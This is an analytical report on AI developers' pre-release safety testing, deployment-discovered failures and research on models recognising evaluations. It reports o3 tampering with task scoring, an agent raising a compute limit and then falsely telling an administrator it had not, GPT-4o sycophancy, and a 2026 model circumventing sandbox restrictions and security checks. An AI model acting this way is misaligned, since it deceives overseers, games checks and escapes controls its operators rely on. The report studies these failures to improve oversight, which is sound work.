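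The fallback partly answers the complaint about the party, because OpenAI had committed itself to a date but not to a particular version of the model. However, the plan would work only if people recognised an alarming result in time, and a week can be enough to run tests but too short to understand a surprising result. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

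According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), outside red teamers spent months with GPT-4o. Both this and the Post's account of a compressed week can be true, because they probably describe different tests. The red teamers worked with unfinished snapshots, whereas the Post's sources were talking about the Preparedness tests for catastrophic harm, which the team planned to start "the moment we have the model". Months of red teaming may well have improved the safeguards, but could not establish how dangerous the finished model was. The compressed week also does not mean that OpenAI spent only a week testing GPT-4o.

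Held said that OpenAI initially left some multimedia features out of the GPT-4o launch to continue its safety work, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that the voice feature would not arrive until autumn for that reason. This is the weak form of iterative deployment, in which OpenAI released the parts it considered ready and kept testing the rest. The system card with its findings dates from August 2024, about three months after the launch, according to OpenAI's list of system cards.

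Two former employees gave the Post's account some general support. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. But Saunders had left in February, before the disputed week, so he was describing the company's general practice rather than these tests.

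In the Post's article, critics blamed the launch date, and OpenAI argued that the tests were sufficient. Nobody quoted defended the schedule on the grounds that OpenAI would learn from its users. The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that the company treated its new procedure as an afterthought. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI's managers were either reckless or thought that worries about current AI were exaggerated. If they thought the worries were exaggerated, they were relying on a low estimate of the danger rather than on the argument that use would reveal it.

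### o3: days instead of months

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The reasoning model o3 was due the following week. Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes one person who knew about the testing of o3: "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." The same person explained that demand had grown and the company wanted the model out faster.

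Several outlets repeated these claims, but they all relied on the Financial Times report and add no independent confirmation. The report's eight sources are still a good number for a story about one company's internal schedule. OpenAI did not dispute that it had shortened the tests, but said it needed less time because it had automated some of them. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

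The comparison with GPT-4 is not entirely fair. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer after training, which includes building safeguards as well as looking for dangers, while the few days for o3 cover only one group of evaluators' testing. But a person familiar with the GPT-4 tests told the Financial Times that the tests had uncovered dangerous capabilities two months in. If o3 had dangers that took as long to find, testers who had only days would have missed them.

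Automation partly addresses the concern about shorter testing. Once testers have discovered a dangerous capability, they can write a test for it and check every later model within hours, so they don't need to repeat the two months spent on GPT-4 to check for the same dangers. But automated tests cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of. Finding new kinds takes people with time to experiment, and a company that saves time by automating its tests may be cutting that work short. It then depends more on its users to find whatever the tests miss, even if it never gives this as its reason for going faster.

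The Financial Times also reported two complaints about what OpenAI tested. One concerned fine-tuning, or training a model further on specialised material, in this case to see how much a determined expert could get out of it. OpenAI had committed to testing customised models for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but had reportedly done so only with older, less capable ones. The Decoder found some support for this in OpenAI's own documents. The safety report for o3-mini, an earlier reasoning model, says that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve a certain biological task, but gives no such result for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning tests, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

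The other complaint was that evaluators received checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the public gets a different version. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* states that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch, but also that METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI could cause catastrophes, spent 15 days evaluating earlier checkpoints of both models.

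METR had fifteen days, which is longer than "just days" suggests but far shorter than six months. According to OpenAI's summary, METR found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of all its attempts at tasks. In one task, which was to make a program run faster, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for example by altering the timing functions to record an implausibly short time. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, told an agent running on one of the models not to change a limit of 100 computing credits. The agent raised the limit to 500 and later told an administrator that it had kept to the original figure. Defenders of early release say only real use will reveal unexpected failures of this kind, but outside testers found these before the launch.

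Neither METR nor Apollo concluded that the models were likely to cause a catastrophe. But METR warned that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a model after training. It recommended also testing during development and looking for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. METR had noticed nothing in o3's outputs to suggest sandbagging, but signs of it might not have appeared there, so more days with the same outputs would not necessarily have settled the question.

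Better information from a developer can make an evaluation more reliable. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, an automated review of the model's reasoning helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a new checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the evaluation a big step forward but warns that the approach needs considerable work as models improve. The number of days allowed for testing, which is the easiest measure for newspapers to report, is therefore an incomplete measure of how well a developer lets others test its models.

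OpenAI had meanwhile changed its rules. The second version of its Preparedness Framework is dated 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times story and one day before the release of o3, the first launch under the new version. Much of the testing, including METR's 15 days, must have begun before then, so outsiders learned what OpenAI's tests had to include only when those tests were over or nearly over.

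### Releases without a safety report, or ahead of one

OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and compiles reports, in early 2025. Nolan and Kahn note that the company published the system card weeks later. In its February 2025 update, OpenAI had said that it would share its safety findings and safeguards in a system card "before we expand access". The launch was therefore a staged release, in which wider access depended on publishing the card.

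Of the five releases, this one has the official explanation closest to iterative deployment. OpenAI made the promise in the same document that linked its Preparedness Framework to iterative deployment, but it did not say that the first users would help complete the tests. The Framework then in force required OpenAI to score the model's risks before any release, however small. The late card does not establish whether it did.

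In April 2025, OpenAI said it would not publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, outperformed it on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, pointed out that OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. The safety evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, though not enough to make it unsafe to release. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 was risky enough to be unsafe to release.

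OpenAI's reason has some basis in its commitments. The White House promise covered models more powerful than the state of the art, and the second Preparedness Framework covers frontier models, but smaller updates only if they turn out unexpectedly capable. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. But a model that is not the most capable available can still create new problems for its users. Jurinčić of the security firm SplxAI told CyberScoop that his team had needed four to five hours to write instructions that worked well with GPT-4.1. He expected many businesses to switch from GPT-4o, and thought that less expert ones would simply reuse their old instructions, which could introduce vulnerabilities. OpenAI's exemption applied to the report, so it does not show that the company left GPT-4.1 untested.

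Google relied on the label "Experimental" when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Kavukcuoglu (2025) introduced the release in *Gemini 2.5* as part of the company's "most intelligent AI model". Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had carried out its internal development and assurance evaluations before the release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". It did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it had given the British institute earlier generations of Gemini.

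Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, three weeks after the launch. It was six pages long, and Google now called the product a "preview". In it, Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon", and a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, explains that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. Under that policy, the technical report was not late, because the release that would require it had not yet happened.

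An "experimental" model can have many users. Google limited what people could do with the preview, but it also made the model widely available to American college students. The provisional labels lasted for more than two months, and when Google later announced an upgraded preview, it was still promising a stable version in a couple of weeks. Google said it had acted on feedback from the previous release, so it was learning from use, but the improvements it listed were to the model's style and structure, not its safety.

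Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, took the late and thin card as a sign that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" when it released the model, and still hadn't by mid-April. If he was right, this would be a clear case of releasing a model before its evaluation was complete. But Bankston also suggested that Google might have finished its tests and now had a policy of withholding the results until everyone could use the model. Google's statement that it ran its evaluations before the release fits the second explanation better, though no outsider confirmed the statement.

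In its technical report on the series, Google (2025) later wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a significant increase in some capabilities but did not reach any of the company's critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, automated AI research or deception. This makes it less likely that people were exposed to an extreme danger in the spring, but it does not justify the timing, because the public could not know the outcome while using the model.

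### Who appealed to learning from use

The table sets the five releases beside ChatGPT agent.

| Release | Objection | Evidence | Developer's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Severe-risk tests in one week; system card three months later | Three anonymous sources in the Sun Journal reprint; OpenAI confirmed the week | None for the schedule; OpenAI said a week was sufficient |
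| Deep research, early 2025 | System card weeks after launch | Nolan and Kahn; an OpenAI document | Staged release, with a card before wider access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Model card three weeks after launch; fuller report later still | Kahn and Nolan; the dated card from Google | "Experimental" and then "preview" label |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No safety report | OpenAI's own statement, in Kahn and Nolan | "Not a frontier model" |
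| o3, April 2025 | Days for some testers; 15 days for METR | Eight anonymous sources, second-hand; the OpenAI system card | Faster automated tests |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Launch with a known weakness and some study left until later | Altman's own post and OpenAI's system card | Iterative deployment |

ChatGPT agent was the only one of these releases for which the developer openly appealed to learning from use, and OpenAI published the agent's test results on the day of the launch. Deep research and Gemini 2.5 Pro were released in a way that implied a trial, but the companies did not present what they would learn as a substitute for tests. OpenAI's recorded replies about GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 do not mention learning from use.

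It was mostly critics who connected shortened testing with iterative deployment. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards, whereas AI companies had an attitude of "putting this out there" and fixing problems later. This fairly describes the strong form of the argument for iterative deployment, but she was inferring it from a missing document. She also named a simpler motive, the pressure to be first. The people who spoke to the Financial Times about o3 likewise blamed competition.

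The companies said that they had completed the tests, or that the release did not yet require a report. This is easier to defend than the claim that safety is a reason to release a model before evaluation is complete. But it gives the companies considerable freedom, because they also decide what completes a test, which models count as frontier models and when a preview becomes a release. Outsiders would need a list of the planned tests, drawn up before the launch, to check whether a company had finished them.

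Late reports also weaken the case for learning from use. Users and independent researchers are more likely to notice something important if they know what the developer has already tested and where the model did badly. Outsiders used Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks, and GPT-4o for about three months, without that information. A developer that expects the public to find faults its own testers missed has a strong reason to publish its test results when it launches the model.

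## What deployment has revealed that testing missed

OpenAI has described in some detail three occasions when people using a model exposed problems that the company's tests had missed. Outside developers and their customers did so with GPT-3, the general public with a ChatGPT update in April 2025, and OpenAI's own staff with a model in 2026. These accounts bear directly on the premise that real use reveals failures that testing missed, but none describes a release made before planned tests were finished. They therefore support the strong form of the argument only if more testing, or a smaller release, would not have found the same problems.

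### GPT-3 and the misuse OpenAI did not expect

When OpenAI opened its API in 2020, it was especially worried about influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). It designed its rules and detection systems around the dangers that research had predicted, such as misleading political text from GPT-3 and malware from Codex. Over the next two years, OpenAI detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam promoting dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies.

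OpenAI had anticipated spam, and said in its launch announcement (OpenAI, 2020) that it would cut off anyone who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It also reviewed each customer's application before it went live, asking how risky it was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. According to the 2022 post, part of the surprise was how common some kinds of misuse were. Testing is a poor way to find that out, because it can show that a model will write an advertisement for a fake cure but not how many people will ask for one.

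However, OpenAI could count only the misuse it caught. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* reports that a group at Georgetown University used GPT-3 to write stories around a false narrative and to slant existing articles, so the model was capable of the misuse OpenAI had feared. OpenAI may have found so many other kinds of misuse partly because they were easier to find. Spammers, for example, work in bulk, while people running a competent influence operation try to look like ordinary customers.

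Use also exposed a safeguard that did not work. OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at a time because earlier influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles by hand. A small pilot study of longer outputs was enough to show that the limits had little effect on how often people broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk.

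A more serious case involved AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used OpenAI's models to write its stories. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the game's developer, Latitude, learned in early 2021 that players were publishing stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children. By then the API had been open for at least six months. OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit this material and told Latitude to quickly build its own filters or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games.

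Latitude rushed out a filter that blocked innocent stories and banned some players by mistake. Until August 2021, its staff also had to read players' stories, which many players considered an invasion of privacy. The AI had produced the passages that got some players banned, because both the material Latitude used for extra training and OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe text. Latitude and OpenAI eventually reached an arrangement, quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, under which Latitude's own models would handle any request that triggered OpenAI's filter.

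More work before release would have prevented part of this. Latitude admits it should have screened its training data better. OpenAI admits it filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it at first regarded the model as an internal research project. A developer also doesn't need experience with users to see the need for a rule against sexual content involving children. But checking the training data would not have revealed how players would use the game.

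A smaller release would probably have revealed much of it too. OpenAI kept a waiting list for the API for well over a year, and the trouble at AI Dungeon came to light during that period. But each approved customer can open an application to the public, so limiting the number of customers does not limit the number of people exposed.

OpenAI does not say how many people the misuse harmed or how long it usually went unnoticed. It admits it was slower to act where it had no clear policy. Afterwards it developed new measures of toxicity and programs to detect erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, and used both to clean the training data of later models. It also concluded that academic test sets often did not reflect the misuse it saw. Some used multiple-choice questions, for example, although customers were asking the model to write text. By the time OpenAI removed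 the waiting list, it also offered customers a free content filter.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it pursued the user's approval at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

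Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies users reported. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Another said that after an hour of conversation the model insisted they were a divine messenger. Some people were provoking the chatbot on purpose, so the worst replies are not representative.

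The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, rates them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. This update included several changes, one of which was a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so these ratings can favor agreement. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

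OpenAI had checked the combined model in several ways before releasing it, including an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds to the company's account, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

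| Check | What it showed | What OpenAI made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests, which use prepared questions | Generally good results, including on behaviour, but no test tracked sycophancy | A reason to launch |
| Safety evaluations | High scores, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries; the tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned malicious users | No obstacle |
| A/B test | Users liked the new version and, according to four employees, were more likely to return daily | The deciding reason to launch |
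| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | Too subjective to outweigh the other results |

OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". The two accounts differ over how clearly the experts warned against it. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate the user, and that three employees recalled a Slack channel set up to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, people at OpenAI recognised the fault before the launch, and the company released the model anyway because users liked it.

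OpenAI would not have had to invent a sycophancy test either. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. A researcher had identified the risk in 2021, and Anthropic, a rival developer, had built an evaluation for it in 2022. Georgetown Law points to two sets of test questions that anyone can download. *Position* (2026) calls sycophancy a predictable failure of models trained on ratings that reward agreement.

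Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had warned about this method. In its experiments, training on simulated user feedback led models to behave harmfully towards particular users. The researchers said they hoped their work would count as evidence against training on user feedback at all.

Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, concluded in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that the company "hadn't run the right tests". He also asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. A bad score might not have stopped the launch, because OpenAI then used its tests of deception and hallucination (the invention of false facts) more to track progress than to block releases. OpenAI would have had to decide in advance to delay a release if a model scored badly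 enough on behaviour.

In its brief, Georgetown Law connects the update to the preceding year, when OpenAI lost many safety researchers and reportedly cut testing time. OpenAI did not give this explanation, and the brief does not show that shorter testing caused this failure. Running the same tests for longer would probably have produced the same good results.

### A quick withdrawal and a slower harm

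OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. It monitored how people used the model over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The public had used the faulty model for four or five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week but gave no figure for how many had received harmful replies.

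The rollback ended the behaviour that people were mocking online, but the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, which included the late-March update that was now back in use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not return to an earlier version because it wanted to keep the late-March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

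Signs of it had already appeared in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said the emails alerted them to behaviour they had not seen before. But the team that investigated misuse was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

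Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases are not limited to the April update, and they do not establish that the chatbot caused every crisis. In August, about five months after the emails, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. OpenAI took months to deal with validation that some users found convincing, although it had taken only two days to notice excessive flattery that users found absurd.

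The A/B test was a smaller release, and it gave false reassurance. Some of the people in trouble came back every day for many hours, and OpenAI counted daily return as a sign of success. A larger trial with the same measures would not have solved this. The full release did help people recognise the behaviour, because vocal users immediately complained about it in public. OpenAI has since proposed an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would give direct feedback before a launch. If it works, the company could hear such complaints without first exposing everyone to the model.

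A longer study might also have exposed the slower harm. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users. They were testing the effects of a new, more humanlike voice, and found that it made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more, so this does not establish that heavy use made them unwell. But the study shows that a developer can investigate effects that take weeks to appear without waiting for a crisis.

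After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users liked the model. In July, Georgetown Law noted that the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford later found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

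The commercial pressure remained, however. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI said that real-world use helps it spot subtle or emerging issues, such as changes in tone, but that it evaluates models extensively for known severe risks before launch. It did not argue from the episode that learning from users could replace those evaluations.

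The episode also casts doubt on the premise that lessons carry over from one system to the next. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. But its staff had dealt with a similar problem in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology and some distraught users said they depended on their chatbots to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes responded with disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Some people at the company had learned about the danger from deployment, but five years later OpenAI still wasn't searching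 conversations for signs of it.

### The long-running model of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's staff tried the long-running model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the isolated environment it was supposed to work in.

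In one case, the model was told to share its results only inside the company, but it followed the rules of the public benchmark it was working on, which called for publication, despite restrictions meant to prevent this. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and persisted after a security check blocked it. Individual steps could look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the result, and OpenAI's existing safeguards were poorly suited to this because they mostly judged one action at a time.

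OpenAI does not say how long employees had been using the model before they noticed, or how long it suspended access. It reports no injuries, but the trial caused a harmless leak that OpenAI could not undo. The company quickly withdrew the published result, a method for training a small language model in fewer steps, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one from an AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which built on the method during a test by another company.

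OpenAI might have caught some of these failures by giving the new model longer tasks before employees began to use it. Its existing tests suited models that work for shorter periods. Testing did more or less find one failure, when the model published its results during an internal evaluation, but that evaluation was designed to measure skill, not to catch disobedience. The model took about an hour to get past the restriction, so a short safety test would probably have ended too early. Testers would also have needed to include obstacles that tempted the model to disobey, and OpenAI knew which ones to choose partly because it had already seen the model fail.

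OpenAI reports that improving its models' results on the tests it built from these failures made them behave more safely in real use. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over a long task, and the retraining dealt with this. When the new monitor pauses a task, the user can look at what happened and let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

Before restoring access, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, though OpenAI gives no figures and warns that the model would not necessarily repeat the same actions. OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. In one of these cases, the model tried to access other employees' computing resources without good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process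 it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. An outside assessor might reasonably have rated these failures as more severe, since the second was harmless only by luck.

Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The episode is a fairly strong case for a limited, closely monitored trial, but not for early public release. OpenAI says it was able to find the problems and pause access because the deployment was limited and monitored. If it had released the model to the public first, many more people would have been running it before OpenAI had a monitor that could recognise this kind of failure.

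### The limits of developers' own accounts

A well-documented case can prove that people using a model found something that a particular set of tests had missed. None of the three cases shows whether users found more than another month of testing would have, because OpenAI did not make that comparison. It would have had to keep testing a model while a limited group used it, then compare the failures each method found and the harm done in the meantime.

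The selection of cases also makes tests look worse than they are, because a list of problems discovered after release doesn't show how many problems testing prevented. When testers find a serious fault and the company repairs it before launch, there is no public failure. The cheating that METR and Apollo found in o3 before its release, for example, appears in a system card, and few people would think of it as an incident.

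Developers also choose which cases to report and which details to include. OpenAI's 2022 post on misuse does not mention the stories that AI Dungeon's players published. The account of those stories comes from Latitude, which had its own reputation to defend and put some of the blame on OpenAI. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI said that its tests had missed a fault and that it reversed the update within days. But employees interviewed by the newspaper said that there had been a warning before the launch and that the restored version had a similar fault.

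Outsiders usually cannot settle such differences themselves. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) explain that a company's own teams can examine a model's internal workings and training, while independent researchers and users can typically only enter requests and study the answers. They add that competition is making companies less open.

Two auditors can disagree about the same data because they apply different standards. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it discriminated against Black defendants because its false alarm rates differed between racial groups. The developer replied that the tool was fair because its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Auditors could likewise disagree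 about whether a chatbot is supportive or sycophantic unless the developer says beforehand what would count as a failure.

They also point out that developers have to correct a deployed system under time pressure, without time to retrain the whole model. This matches what happened in April 2025, when OpenAI first changed the model's instructions and then went back to an older version that was also too flattering. A developer that finds the same fault before release has more time to repair it properly.

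Some harms may never appear in these accounts, because the people responsible hide them, the harms build up slowly, or the developer is not looking for them. In 2022, OpenAI asked what kinds of incidents the company might still be missing. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. The figure does not show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed, or whether they would have been unwell without it.

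## Experiments on how well pre-release tests predict behaviour in use

Cases such as the GPT-4o sycophancy update show that tests can miss a fault, but they don't show how well tests predict behaviour in general. To measure that, researchers have to compare models' test results with how the same models behave in use. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between the two the evaluation gap, and give three reasons for it.

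Many tests do not measure what they claim to measure. A model can often get through a multiple-choice test by taking shortcuts, so its score overstates its ability. Scores can also understate ability, because some models in experiments have deliberately underperformed. To test some dangerous abilities directly, evaluators might have to ask the model to do something dangerous, such as part of the work of developing a weapon.

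Good scores also do not guarantee good behaviour with real users. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which extra training to sound warm made models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable ones. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only during deployment. The study supports the weaker conclusion that standard tests can miss some harms, since researchers found these errors in an experiment once they looked for them. A medical study supports the inference better, because models with strong test results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

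The remaining reason is that nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. Researchers have got past models' refusals just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Testers can add a trick like this to their tests once somebody has found it, but they cannot know how many others there are. Unforeseen failures are a better argument for learning from use than poor measurement is, because developers can deal with poor measurement by writing better tests, without releasing anything.

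### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness widens the gap if models can tell tests from real use and then act on the difference.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about whether each one came from a test. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

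These models were answering a direct question, but some also say unprompted that they suspect a test. Others may recognise a test without saying so. Li and colleagues note that, according to Anthropic, the share of cases in which its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions rose from 20% to 80% over the course of its training.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. When OpenAI trained o3 to reason about rules against scheming, the share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI warned that the model might have become better at recognising tests, which would make the improvement look larger than it was. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

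*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments with differing results. In one, inserting or removing remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning changed its rate of covert actions. But when Knecht and colleagues tried this with open-weight reasoning models, it had little or no effect on the models' answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently. A developer therefore cannot tell from *EvalDetectBench* scores how much to distrust its test results.

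*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) explains that a model may appear safer partly because it recognises a test. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also misbehave because it has worked out that its actions will have no real consequences, so a developer cannot assume that a model is worse than it looks. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. An unusable result is a reason to look for a more realistic test, and a reason for public release only if no such test exists.

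### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method of simulating deployment, which it announced in June 2026, is an attempt at a more realistic test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out the steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with a released model, after software has removed information that identifies the users. They keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and delete everything after it.
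2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Another model grades every reply, using fixed instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it marks as bad is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the new model, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

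This is a good experiment because it compares forecasts with behaviour after release. A forecast that 20 in 100,000 replies will contain harassment can turn out badly wrong, whereas an ordinary test score is hard to prove wrong.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

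The researchers reconstructed forecasts for the earlier models after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, then improved the simulation and registered the main forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so they still made the main forecasts without knowing the outcome.

The simulated conversations seem to have looked real to GPT-5.2. When the researchers asked it to sort records into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It recognised at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of traditional test, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The models in *EvalDetectBench* made more mistakes, so the result probably depends a good deal on which tests and conversations researchers choose. GPT-5.2 also reasoned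 about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations, which are easier to make realistic than conversations where a new model takes over from an older one. Li and colleagues found that models' guesses about whether a conversation came from real use depended partly on which company's model had written it. Conversations written by Anthropic's Claude looked most like real use, and the difference remained even after another model rewrote the last nine messages. This may be a small problem for OpenAI, which replays conversations from its own closely related models, but a developer that used a competitor's conversations would have to allow for it.

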